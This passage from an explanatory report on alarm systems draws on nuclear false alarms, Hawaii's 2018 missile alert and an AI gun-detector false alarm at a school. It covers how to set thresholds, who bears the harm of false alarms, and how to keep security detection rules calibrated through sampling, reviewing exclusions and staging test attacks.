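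The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. The communications equipment constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some zeros with twos. At Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, the screens showed two missiles and then many more. Officers there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack, and the displays at different command centres did not match. Bomber crews had meanwhile started their engines. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the people in the system had correctly judged the machines to be wrong.

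The Soviet case is less well documented, because no official report is public and the account rests largely on what the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, and a retired general said years later. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had shown nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds probably caused the false alarm.

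Petrov's reasoning resembles Bayes' rule. Nuclear attacks are extremely rare, and an attack with only five missiles would be rarer still, so even a confident alarm left the probability of a real attack low. But radar could not detect missiles until they had risen above the horizon, so the lack of radar detections in the first minutes was weak evidence against an attack. Petrov had to decide before independent confirmation could arrive. An officer who followed the procedure more strictly might have reported the warning to his superiors as real.

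Hawaii's false alarm of 13 January 2018 came from a drill, not a detector error. The US Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor at the state's emergency agency began the drill unannounced at a change of shift. The recorded message said "exercise" but also contained the words "this is not a drill". The employee on duty said they took it for a real attack and, at 8:07 am, sent a warning to phones across the state telling people to seek shelter. The software required confirmation only from that same employee.

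State officials confirmed with the military within about three minutes that no missile was coming. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the warning, which stopped further transmission but left the message on phones that had already received it. The agency had no prepared text for a correction and was unsure which kind of message it could use. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning, by which time a missile from North Korea would have landed.

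| Case | Independent check | Time before people learned the alarm was false | Action in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | Radar and satellite stations | Minutes | Fighters took off |
| United States, June 1980 | NORAD's own data | Minutes | Bomber crews started engines |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Radar, too early to settle it | Minutes | None, because Petrov reported a malfunction |
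| Hawaii, 2018 | The US military | 38 minutes | The public took shelter |
| Kenwood, 2025 | None; two minutes' review of the same image | After the search | Police handcuffed four teenagers |

In the American cases, the officers who received the alarm could speak directly to the people who held other evidence. In Hawaii and at Kenwood, the systems could send an alarm to many people in seconds, but the officials who knew it was false could not quickly reach everyone who had received it. A site can test this in a drill by sending a false alarm, cancelling it, and timing how long the last recipient takes to learn of the cancellation. That time should be shorter than the time it takes to carry out the strongest response.

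After its false missile alert in 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency required a second person to approve a warning. This delays the warning by seconds, which matter if a missile is minutes away. Two people who hear the same misleading recording may make the same mistake, so the second person should check with a separate source, such as the military command that tracks launches.

### Who bears the errors

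The cost rule adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. Suppose a district with 100,000 pupils has ten needless armed stops a year. On average, a pupil has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stopped that year. If all ten stops happen among the 10,000 pupils who wait outside after evening sports, their chance is 1 in 1,000 and everyone else's is zero. Those pupils bear all the harm of false alarms but get the same protection from guns as everyone else. The rule gives the same threshold whether the stops are spread evenly or concentrated in this group, because the total harm is the same.

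All four teenagers at Kenwood are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it considers moving objects and not race or gender. But software that does not consider race can still make more errors for some groups, as facial recognition has at low thresholds. Finding out whether false alarms are equally common for all pupils would require counting them by group. The inspector general's finding also does not cover the people who acted after the software's alert. Allen's grandfather also questioned their part in it, asking whether the principal would have raised the alarm about white pupils.

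The harm also outlasted the search. The Banner reported about a month later that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had stopped him. According to the complaint, the principal texted staff afterwards, "No worries," with four laughing emojis. If that is accurate, the principal, who had set off the response, found it easy to treat as a minor mix-up because someone else had been harmed.

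The people who make these decisions are also blamed more for missed threats than for false alarms. A principal who ignores a picture of a real gun may have to live with a pupil's death and would probably lose the job, while calling the police needlessly has rarely carried a comparable penalty. A vendor has similar reasons to prefer false alarms, unless courts make it pay for them too. Of the two lawsuits against Omnilert, the Antioch suit gives it a reason to lower its threshold and the Kenwood suit a reason to raise it. Damages from the two cases would not necessarily balance, because courts award them for provable injuries and most false alarms never lead to a claim.

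None of these people is well placed to choose the balance alone. A vendor can show how the hit rate and the number of alarms change with the threshold, and safety staff can say how many alarms they can review. An elected school board should decide how many needless stops are acceptable in return for a given chance of finding a gun, after hearing from the families whose children face both risks. The police should decide, within the law, what evidence an armed stop requires, because they carry it out. The board can then choose any threshold that keeps needless stops within its limit and produces no more alarms than staff can review.

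Pupils as a group are harmed by both missed guns and false alarms, so a school that protects them from guns is also acting for those it might wrongly stop. That reasoning fails when the false alarms fall mostly on some pupils, and it doesn't justify leaving families out of the decision. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that districts consult families and students about whether to use such systems at all, and publish the errors and outcomes. Useful figures would include the number of alarms, police dispatches, stops, weapons found and known misses, with stops broken down by race and school.

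Police officers may reasonably object that a call marked "unconfirmed AI alarm" could make them less careful, which would endanger them if the gun is real. But they can take cover and watch from a distance without pointing a gun at anyone, and at Kenwood a closer look might have been enough to recognise a bag of Doritos. If they cannot see the person's hands clearly, they can ask the school for a live camera view or ask whether reviewers have cancelled the alarm. Neither would have helped if Allen had been holding a gun and started shooting, so the school must send a validated alarm through at once and say plainly that someone has confirmed it.

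## Keeping the system calibrated after it goes live

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date as attackers, equipment and staff change, so somebody has to keep adjusting it. The people adjusting it usually see nearly every false alarm but hardly any of the threats the system missed. Unless they look for those missed threats, their adjustments will tend to make the system raise fewer alarms and miss more threats.

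### Why tuning by complaint leads to misses

At a threshold of 3.2, the grid company's analyst handles about 25,000 false alarms a year, and the detector misses about eight attacks. If the company discovers only two of those attacks, months later, staff will know of about 12,500 false alarms for every miss, which gives them far more reason to raise the threshold than to lower it. But the company estimated earlier that a miss is as bad as 78,400 false alarms, and by that estimate the eight misses did about 25 times as much harm as all the false alarms together.

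If a manager responds to the complaints by raising the threshold to 4, alarms fall from 69 a day to three, and the share that are real rises from one in 870 to one in 64. The analyst is happier, and every figure the company routinely collects improves. Missed attacks rise from about eight a year to 18, but the company has no record of most of them.

Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023), in *Alert Alchemy*, interviewed 17 people who write or manage network detection rules at nine organisations. All 17 judged a rule by how many alarms it raised and 16 by how many were false, but only three named misses as a main concern. One of those three worked in incident response and had to deal with missed attacks. The researchers found almost no process by which a missed attack led staff to change the rules. Seven of the 17 worked for one company, so the overall imbalance is more informative than the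 exact counts.

One organisation tested new rules on its biggest customers' traffic and assumed a rule was well written if it raised no alerts. This test does catch rules that would flood analysts with alerts, but a rule that could never match anything because of a typo would also pass.

### Sampling below the threshold

A site that checks only its alarms will overestimate its hit rate, because it learns of few of its misses. In the cargo example, staff find 90 bombs among the 590 items that raised an alarm and know of no others, so they calculate a hit rate of 100%. If they later learn of one missed bomb, the estimate drops to 90 out of 91, still far above the true 90%. They would also calculate 100% for a scanner that caught only 40 of the 100 bombs if they knew of no misses.

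Staff can correct the estimate by opening a random sample of the items that raised no alarm. If they find H threats among the alarms and M more in a sample that covers a fraction s of the silent items, then

estimated hit rate = H / (H + M/s)

Suppose staff open 951 of the 9,510 silent items, or one in ten. On average they find one bomb, which stands for ten missed bombs, so they estimate the hit rate at 90/(90 + 10), or 90%. A single sample can mislead, though. It has a 35% chance of containing no bomb, which would again suggest a hit rate of 100%, and a 19% chance of containing two, which would suggest 82%. Staff should therefore add up the results of many samples before they move the threshold.

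Staff can get more from each check by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 510 of the silent items scored just below the threshold and contain eight of the ten missed bombs. Staff could open half of those and 5% of the other 9,000, or 705 items instead of 951. To estimate the total number of misses, they would count each bomb found near the threshold as two and each one found elsewhere as 20. The chance of finding no bombs falls from 35% to less than 1%. They should never stop sampling low-scoring items entirely, because the checks would then never find a bomb that the scanner scores very low. The sample also supplies better training data, since a detector retrained only on past alarms gets no examples of the kinds of threat it has been missing.

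Sampling works much less well when threats are as rare as they are on the grid company's network. Even among events that score from 2.5 up to the threshold of 3.2, only one in 38,000 is an attack. If the analyst spent all 75 of the day's spare checks on these events, pausing whenever an alarm came in, they would find a missed attack about once every 17 months. A site with threats this rare has to test its system with staged ones.

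### Exclusions that nobody removes

Staff often quiet a noisy rule with an *exclusion*, an instruction to ignore one kind of event, such as anything done by the backup program. An exclusion works like an infinitely high threshold for that kind of event. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracked exclusions in Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that security teams convert for their own tools. Over nine years and 8,234 revisions to the rules' logic, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for each withdrawal. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up ignoring more than when they started and 37 ignoring less.

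Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after someone added them. Three-quarters of the removals came within the first year. The researchers suggest that alarms prompt people to review a rule, so an exclusion takes away the signal that would lead anyone to reconsider it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the timing of the removals.

Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the collection's only cover for an attack technique as on other rules. Of the 71 exclusions on these rules, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on the rest. Only eight exclusions in the smaller group had been removed, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference, but there is no sign that maintainers reviewed the riskier exclusions first.

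One rule flags programs that load a Windows component used for backup copies of files, which ransomware also does just before it encrypts a disk. Over the years the rule accumulated 27 exclusions. Maintainers later replaced three with slightly reworded equivalents. In October 2022 they excluded everything in the Program Files folders and left a comment telling users to replace this exclusion with ones for the exact applications they run. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later, and any company that copies the rule without reading the comment inherits it.

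Some exclusions are also easy to exploit. If a rule ignores any program called backup.exe, an attacker can give a malicious program that name. An intruder without administrator rights could imitate 64% of the file names and paths that maintainers excluded. Another 33% were in protected system folders, where an intruder would first need those rights.

The study covers only the text of rules, so it can't show whether the excluded activity was harmless, whether any attacker used a gap, or what a company changed after copying the rules. An exclusion that has lasted three years may still be right. One written for Windows' own update program, for example, should last as long as Windows does. One author checked the counting method by hand on 120 revisions, could not classify 27 of them, and confirmed 83% of the additions that were clear enough to judge. The method also misses some kinds of narrowing,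 such as when a rule replaces two excluded programs with a whole folder, so the true imbalance is probably larger than 5.4 to 1.

### Alarms that designers are afraid to remove

Designers who never have to answer the alarms face the opposite pressure. The best-known case is prescribing software, which warns doctors about drugs that may interact. *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (Greenberg and Ridgely, 2011) argues that vendors may resist cutting the warnings because they fear lawsuits. A patient harmed after a vendor removed a warning could blame the vendor, but if the doctor had clicked past that warning among hundreds of others, the doctor would be easier to blame. Greenberg and Ridgely point out that surplus warnings may therefore increase the legal risk for doctors who ignore them or switch them off.

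A year later, in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), Ridgely and Greenberg wrote that the market had not solved the problem and that medicine needed a better list of the interactions that deserve a warning. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide on the US government's patient-safety website, reports that clinicians override the vast majority of these warnings, including many labelled critical. It also reports progress on guidelines that separate high-severity warnings, which systems should keep, from low-severity ones, which they could drop or show without interrupting the clinician. Vendors could cite an agreed list in court. These sources base their arguments on legal incentives and don't count lawsuits, so it is unclear how large the legal risk of removing a warning is.

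Vendors of security rules have a similar incentive, because broad coverage helps sell a product while the buyer's staff deal with the unnecessary alerts. One vendor began flagging all use of an outdated file-sharing protocol that many companies still relied on. An interviewee told Vermeer and colleagues that the rule "broke everything" when it reached the interviewee's centre.

Fear of lawsuits leads the vendor to keep adding alarms, while complaints push the staff to exclude them in a hurry. The site can end up with both too many useless alarms and a growing set of undocumented gaps. When the same people are responsible for both useless alarms and missed threats, they have a reason to remove the useless alarms carefully.

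### Staging threats to count the misses

Many airports measure misses by inserting fake threats into screeners' daily work. The system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener it was fake. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The fakes appeared in 2.9% of bags.

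In nearly 1,200 covert tests, screeners who did better on the fakes were also more likely to catch people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. An earlier study by other researchers had found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another, so the larger sample is useful support.

Judging one screener takes many fake threat images, because some are much harder to spot than others. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences and the rest is chance. If fakes appear in 2.9% of bags, a screener has to inspect about 3,400 bags to see 100 of them. A reliability of 0.7 is too low for decisions about someone's job. A reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 images and 0.9 about 390, according to the formula the researchers tested.

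The fake threats that X-ray systems insert into baggage images do not always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for weapons placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for those placed in a bag. Screeners at the airport that supplied the images caught 88% of the fakes, but they may have caught some by spotting the flaw instead of the weapon.

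The scores also leave out false alarms. The system at Buser's airport recorded only whether screeners caught or missed a fake, so someone who reported every bag would get a perfect score. The fakes also test only the person looking at the screen, not whether the machine would produce a usable image of a new kind of explosive.

Operations centres can test the detector and the analysts together. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that takes recorded attack traffic, changes the addresses to match the organisation's own network, and plays it into the monitoring system at a chosen time. Because the testers know what they injected, they can check the analysts' reports against it. The idea comes from physicists, who inject false signals into gravitational-wave detectors to find out whether the team would notice a real one.

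In a test of the method, 124 students worked as analysts in 63 small groups for 50 minutes, using a real centre's tools and recorded traffic. About half of the groups had the default rules. The others had the same set without 2,753 rules for things the university did not need to monitor, such as chat programs. One attack, based on the Mirai malware, set off several serious alarms, while the other, on the Exim mail server program, set off just one.

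| | Default rules | Without 2,753 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 32 | 31 |
| Reported the Mirai attack | 10 | 12 |
| Reported the Exim attack | 9 | 17 |
| Reported both | 1 | 7 |
| Reported neither | 14 | 9 |

Removing the noisy rules helped most with the attack that was easiest to overlook. The small difference for Mirai could be due to chance. Among groups that found an attack, those with fewer rules were no better at working out how it had happened.

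The participants were students, not analysts, and they knew that at least one attack was coming and earned extra credit for finding it. Two attacks are also a small sample of what a centre might face. The biggest limit for anyone deciding which rules to drop is that none of the 2,753 rules would have detected either attack, so the experiment could show the benefit of removing them but not the harm. A centre that wants to measure both should also inject attacks that only the rules it plans to drop would catch.

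If the grid company staged three test attacks a month, it would have 36 results a year, enough to estimate a hit rate of about 90% to within ten points. The company should record separately whether each attack raised an alarm, whether an analyst opened the alarm within the hour, and whether the analyst recognised the attack. If 29 of the 36 attacks raise an alarm and analysts open 28 of the alarms but recognise only 15 attacks, lowering the threshold would be the wrong remedy, because most of the failures happen after the alarm is opened. One person on each shift must also know about the test and be able to stop the response before anyone disconnects a substation.

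### Reviewing the attacks that got through

Staged threats cover only what the testers thought of, so a site also needs to learn from real threats that the system missed. The reviewer should find where the system failed, because failures at different points need different repairs.

| What the review finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| No sensor recorded the activity | Add a source of data |
| Sensors recorded it but no rule or model looked for it | Write a rule or retrain the detector |
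| An exclusion hid it | Narrow or remove the exclusion |
| It scored below the threshold | Work out what a lower threshold would cost |
| It raised an alarm that nobody opened in time | Cut the alarm load or add staff |
| Someone opened the alarm and dismissed it | Show better evidence with the alarm |

After the system misses a damaging attack, managers are likely to lower the threshold enough to have caught it. If the attack scored 2.4, the grid company would then get about 820 alarms a day, 12 times as many as now and far more than one analyst can check. A new rule for that type of attack would probably add many fewer alarms.

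Reviews show how a system fails but not how often, because they cover only the misses that someone discovered. PSNet cites a 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation that linked more than 200 deaths over five years to hospital staff who failed to respond properly to monitor alarms. That is strong evidence of a serious problem, but it does not give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many similar deaths went unrecognised or how many alarms staff answered in time.

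### Rewriting noisy rules instead of switching them off

A noisy rule often has a design fault that its owner can repair. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied a commercial operations centre whose rules raised about 30 million alarms at two customers in 390 days. They recommend that a rule detect the harmful act itself where possible, instead of a sign that harmless programs share. It should raise an alarm only when an attack succeeds, limit repeat alarms, and include exceptions for known harmless causes. To avoid losing coverage, it should also match features that stay the same when an attacker varies the method, wherever they appear in the traffic.

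For example, one rule raised an alarm whenever anyone requested the administrator page of a web program called ColdFusion, even on servers that did not run it. The researchers' version waits for the server's reply and raises an alarm only if the server grants the request. An analyst at the centre rewrote a set of noisy rules along these lines, and the centre ran the old and new versions side by side for 27 days. The new versions raised 167,245 fewer alarms, a 98% reduction.

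On a standard set of recorded attacks, the new rules caught the same successful attacks as the old rules and ignored some failed attempts. That set contains only a few kinds of attack, and the 27-day trial compared alarm counts but did not test for missed attacks. Some of the recommendations also conflict. In three of the six groups of rules that the researchers compared, rules written to catch more variants of an attack raised significantly more alarms.

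Deleting old rules is risky because they can catch incidents that newer rules miss. Of the 42 incidents that the centre reported to the two customers, ten were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One of these rules, written for the Zeus malware and last updated in 2014, caught a different infection that behaved similarly. Another four incidents were detected only by rules less than about a week old, so the centre needed both its archive and its daily updates. The centre believed it had missed no incidents in that period, but it was relying on its customers' reports, and they may have missed some too.

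### A maintenance routine

Every alarm needs a named owner who approves changes to it and can explain why it exists. The owner should be accountable for missed threats as well as noise, so someone from incident response is a good choice, or at least a good second approver. When Vermeer and colleagues asked 17 people for possible improvements, the most common request, made by six of them, was for better records, for example of what colleagues had changed in a rule.

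Every exclusion should carry an expiry or review date, as Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose, and a year is a sensible default. The record should also give the reason for the exclusion and who added it. The exclusion should not lapse automatically on that date, because the old noise might return overnight. Instead, the system should silently log the events each exclusion hides. If an exclusion for backup software has hidden nothing for six months, the software has probably gone and the owner can safely remove the exclusion. If it suddenly hides events from a machine that has never run backups, somebody should investigate at once.

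A site with hundreds of old exclusions should first review those that are both broad and easy for an intruder to imitate. In the Sigma collection, 657 of the 5,336 excluded names and paths meet both criteria. One person could review them in about three weeks, at ten minutes each. If a rule is the only one that detects a serious attack, its owner should also review its exclusions early.

The site should recalculate the threshold when the base rate, the staffing or the equipment changes, and otherwise perhaps twice a year. Small shifts in scores matter when threats are rare. If new servers raise the grid company's harmless scores by 0.3 on average, the alarms at a threshold of 3.2 jump from 69 to 187 a day, too many for one analyst to check. If a failing sensor lowers all the scores by 0.3, the alarms drop to 23 a day and the hit rate falls from 79% to 69%. Complaints would reveal the rise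 in alarms within a day, but the fall would look like an improvement. The company should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in alarms as promptly as a rise.

These records would let the owner spot most such problems:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every event's score, or at least a daily count by score band | Shows drift, and what another threshold would have done |
| Threshold and rule version in force at each alarm | Links a change in results to a change in settings |
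| Times when the alarm sounded and when someone opened and closed it | Separates waiting from working time |
| Verdict: real, false or benign trigger, with the evidence | Gives precision, and shows whether to repair the detector or adapt it to the site |
| Alarms that nobody opened | Shows overload that precision hides |
| Results of staged threats and of sampling below the threshold | Gives the hit rate |
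| Every known miss, and how someone discovered it | Guides repairs |

The verdicts need spot checks. An analyst in a hurry may mark a real attack as a benign trigger, and that error then becomes a reason to raise the threshold. A second person could recheck a few closed alarms each week without seeing the original verdict.

Before a new threshold, rule or exclusion goes live, the owner should replay the site's past and staged attacks through the changed system. If an attack that used to raise an alarm no longer does, the owner has to decide whether having fewer alarms justifies missing that attack, and sign the decision.
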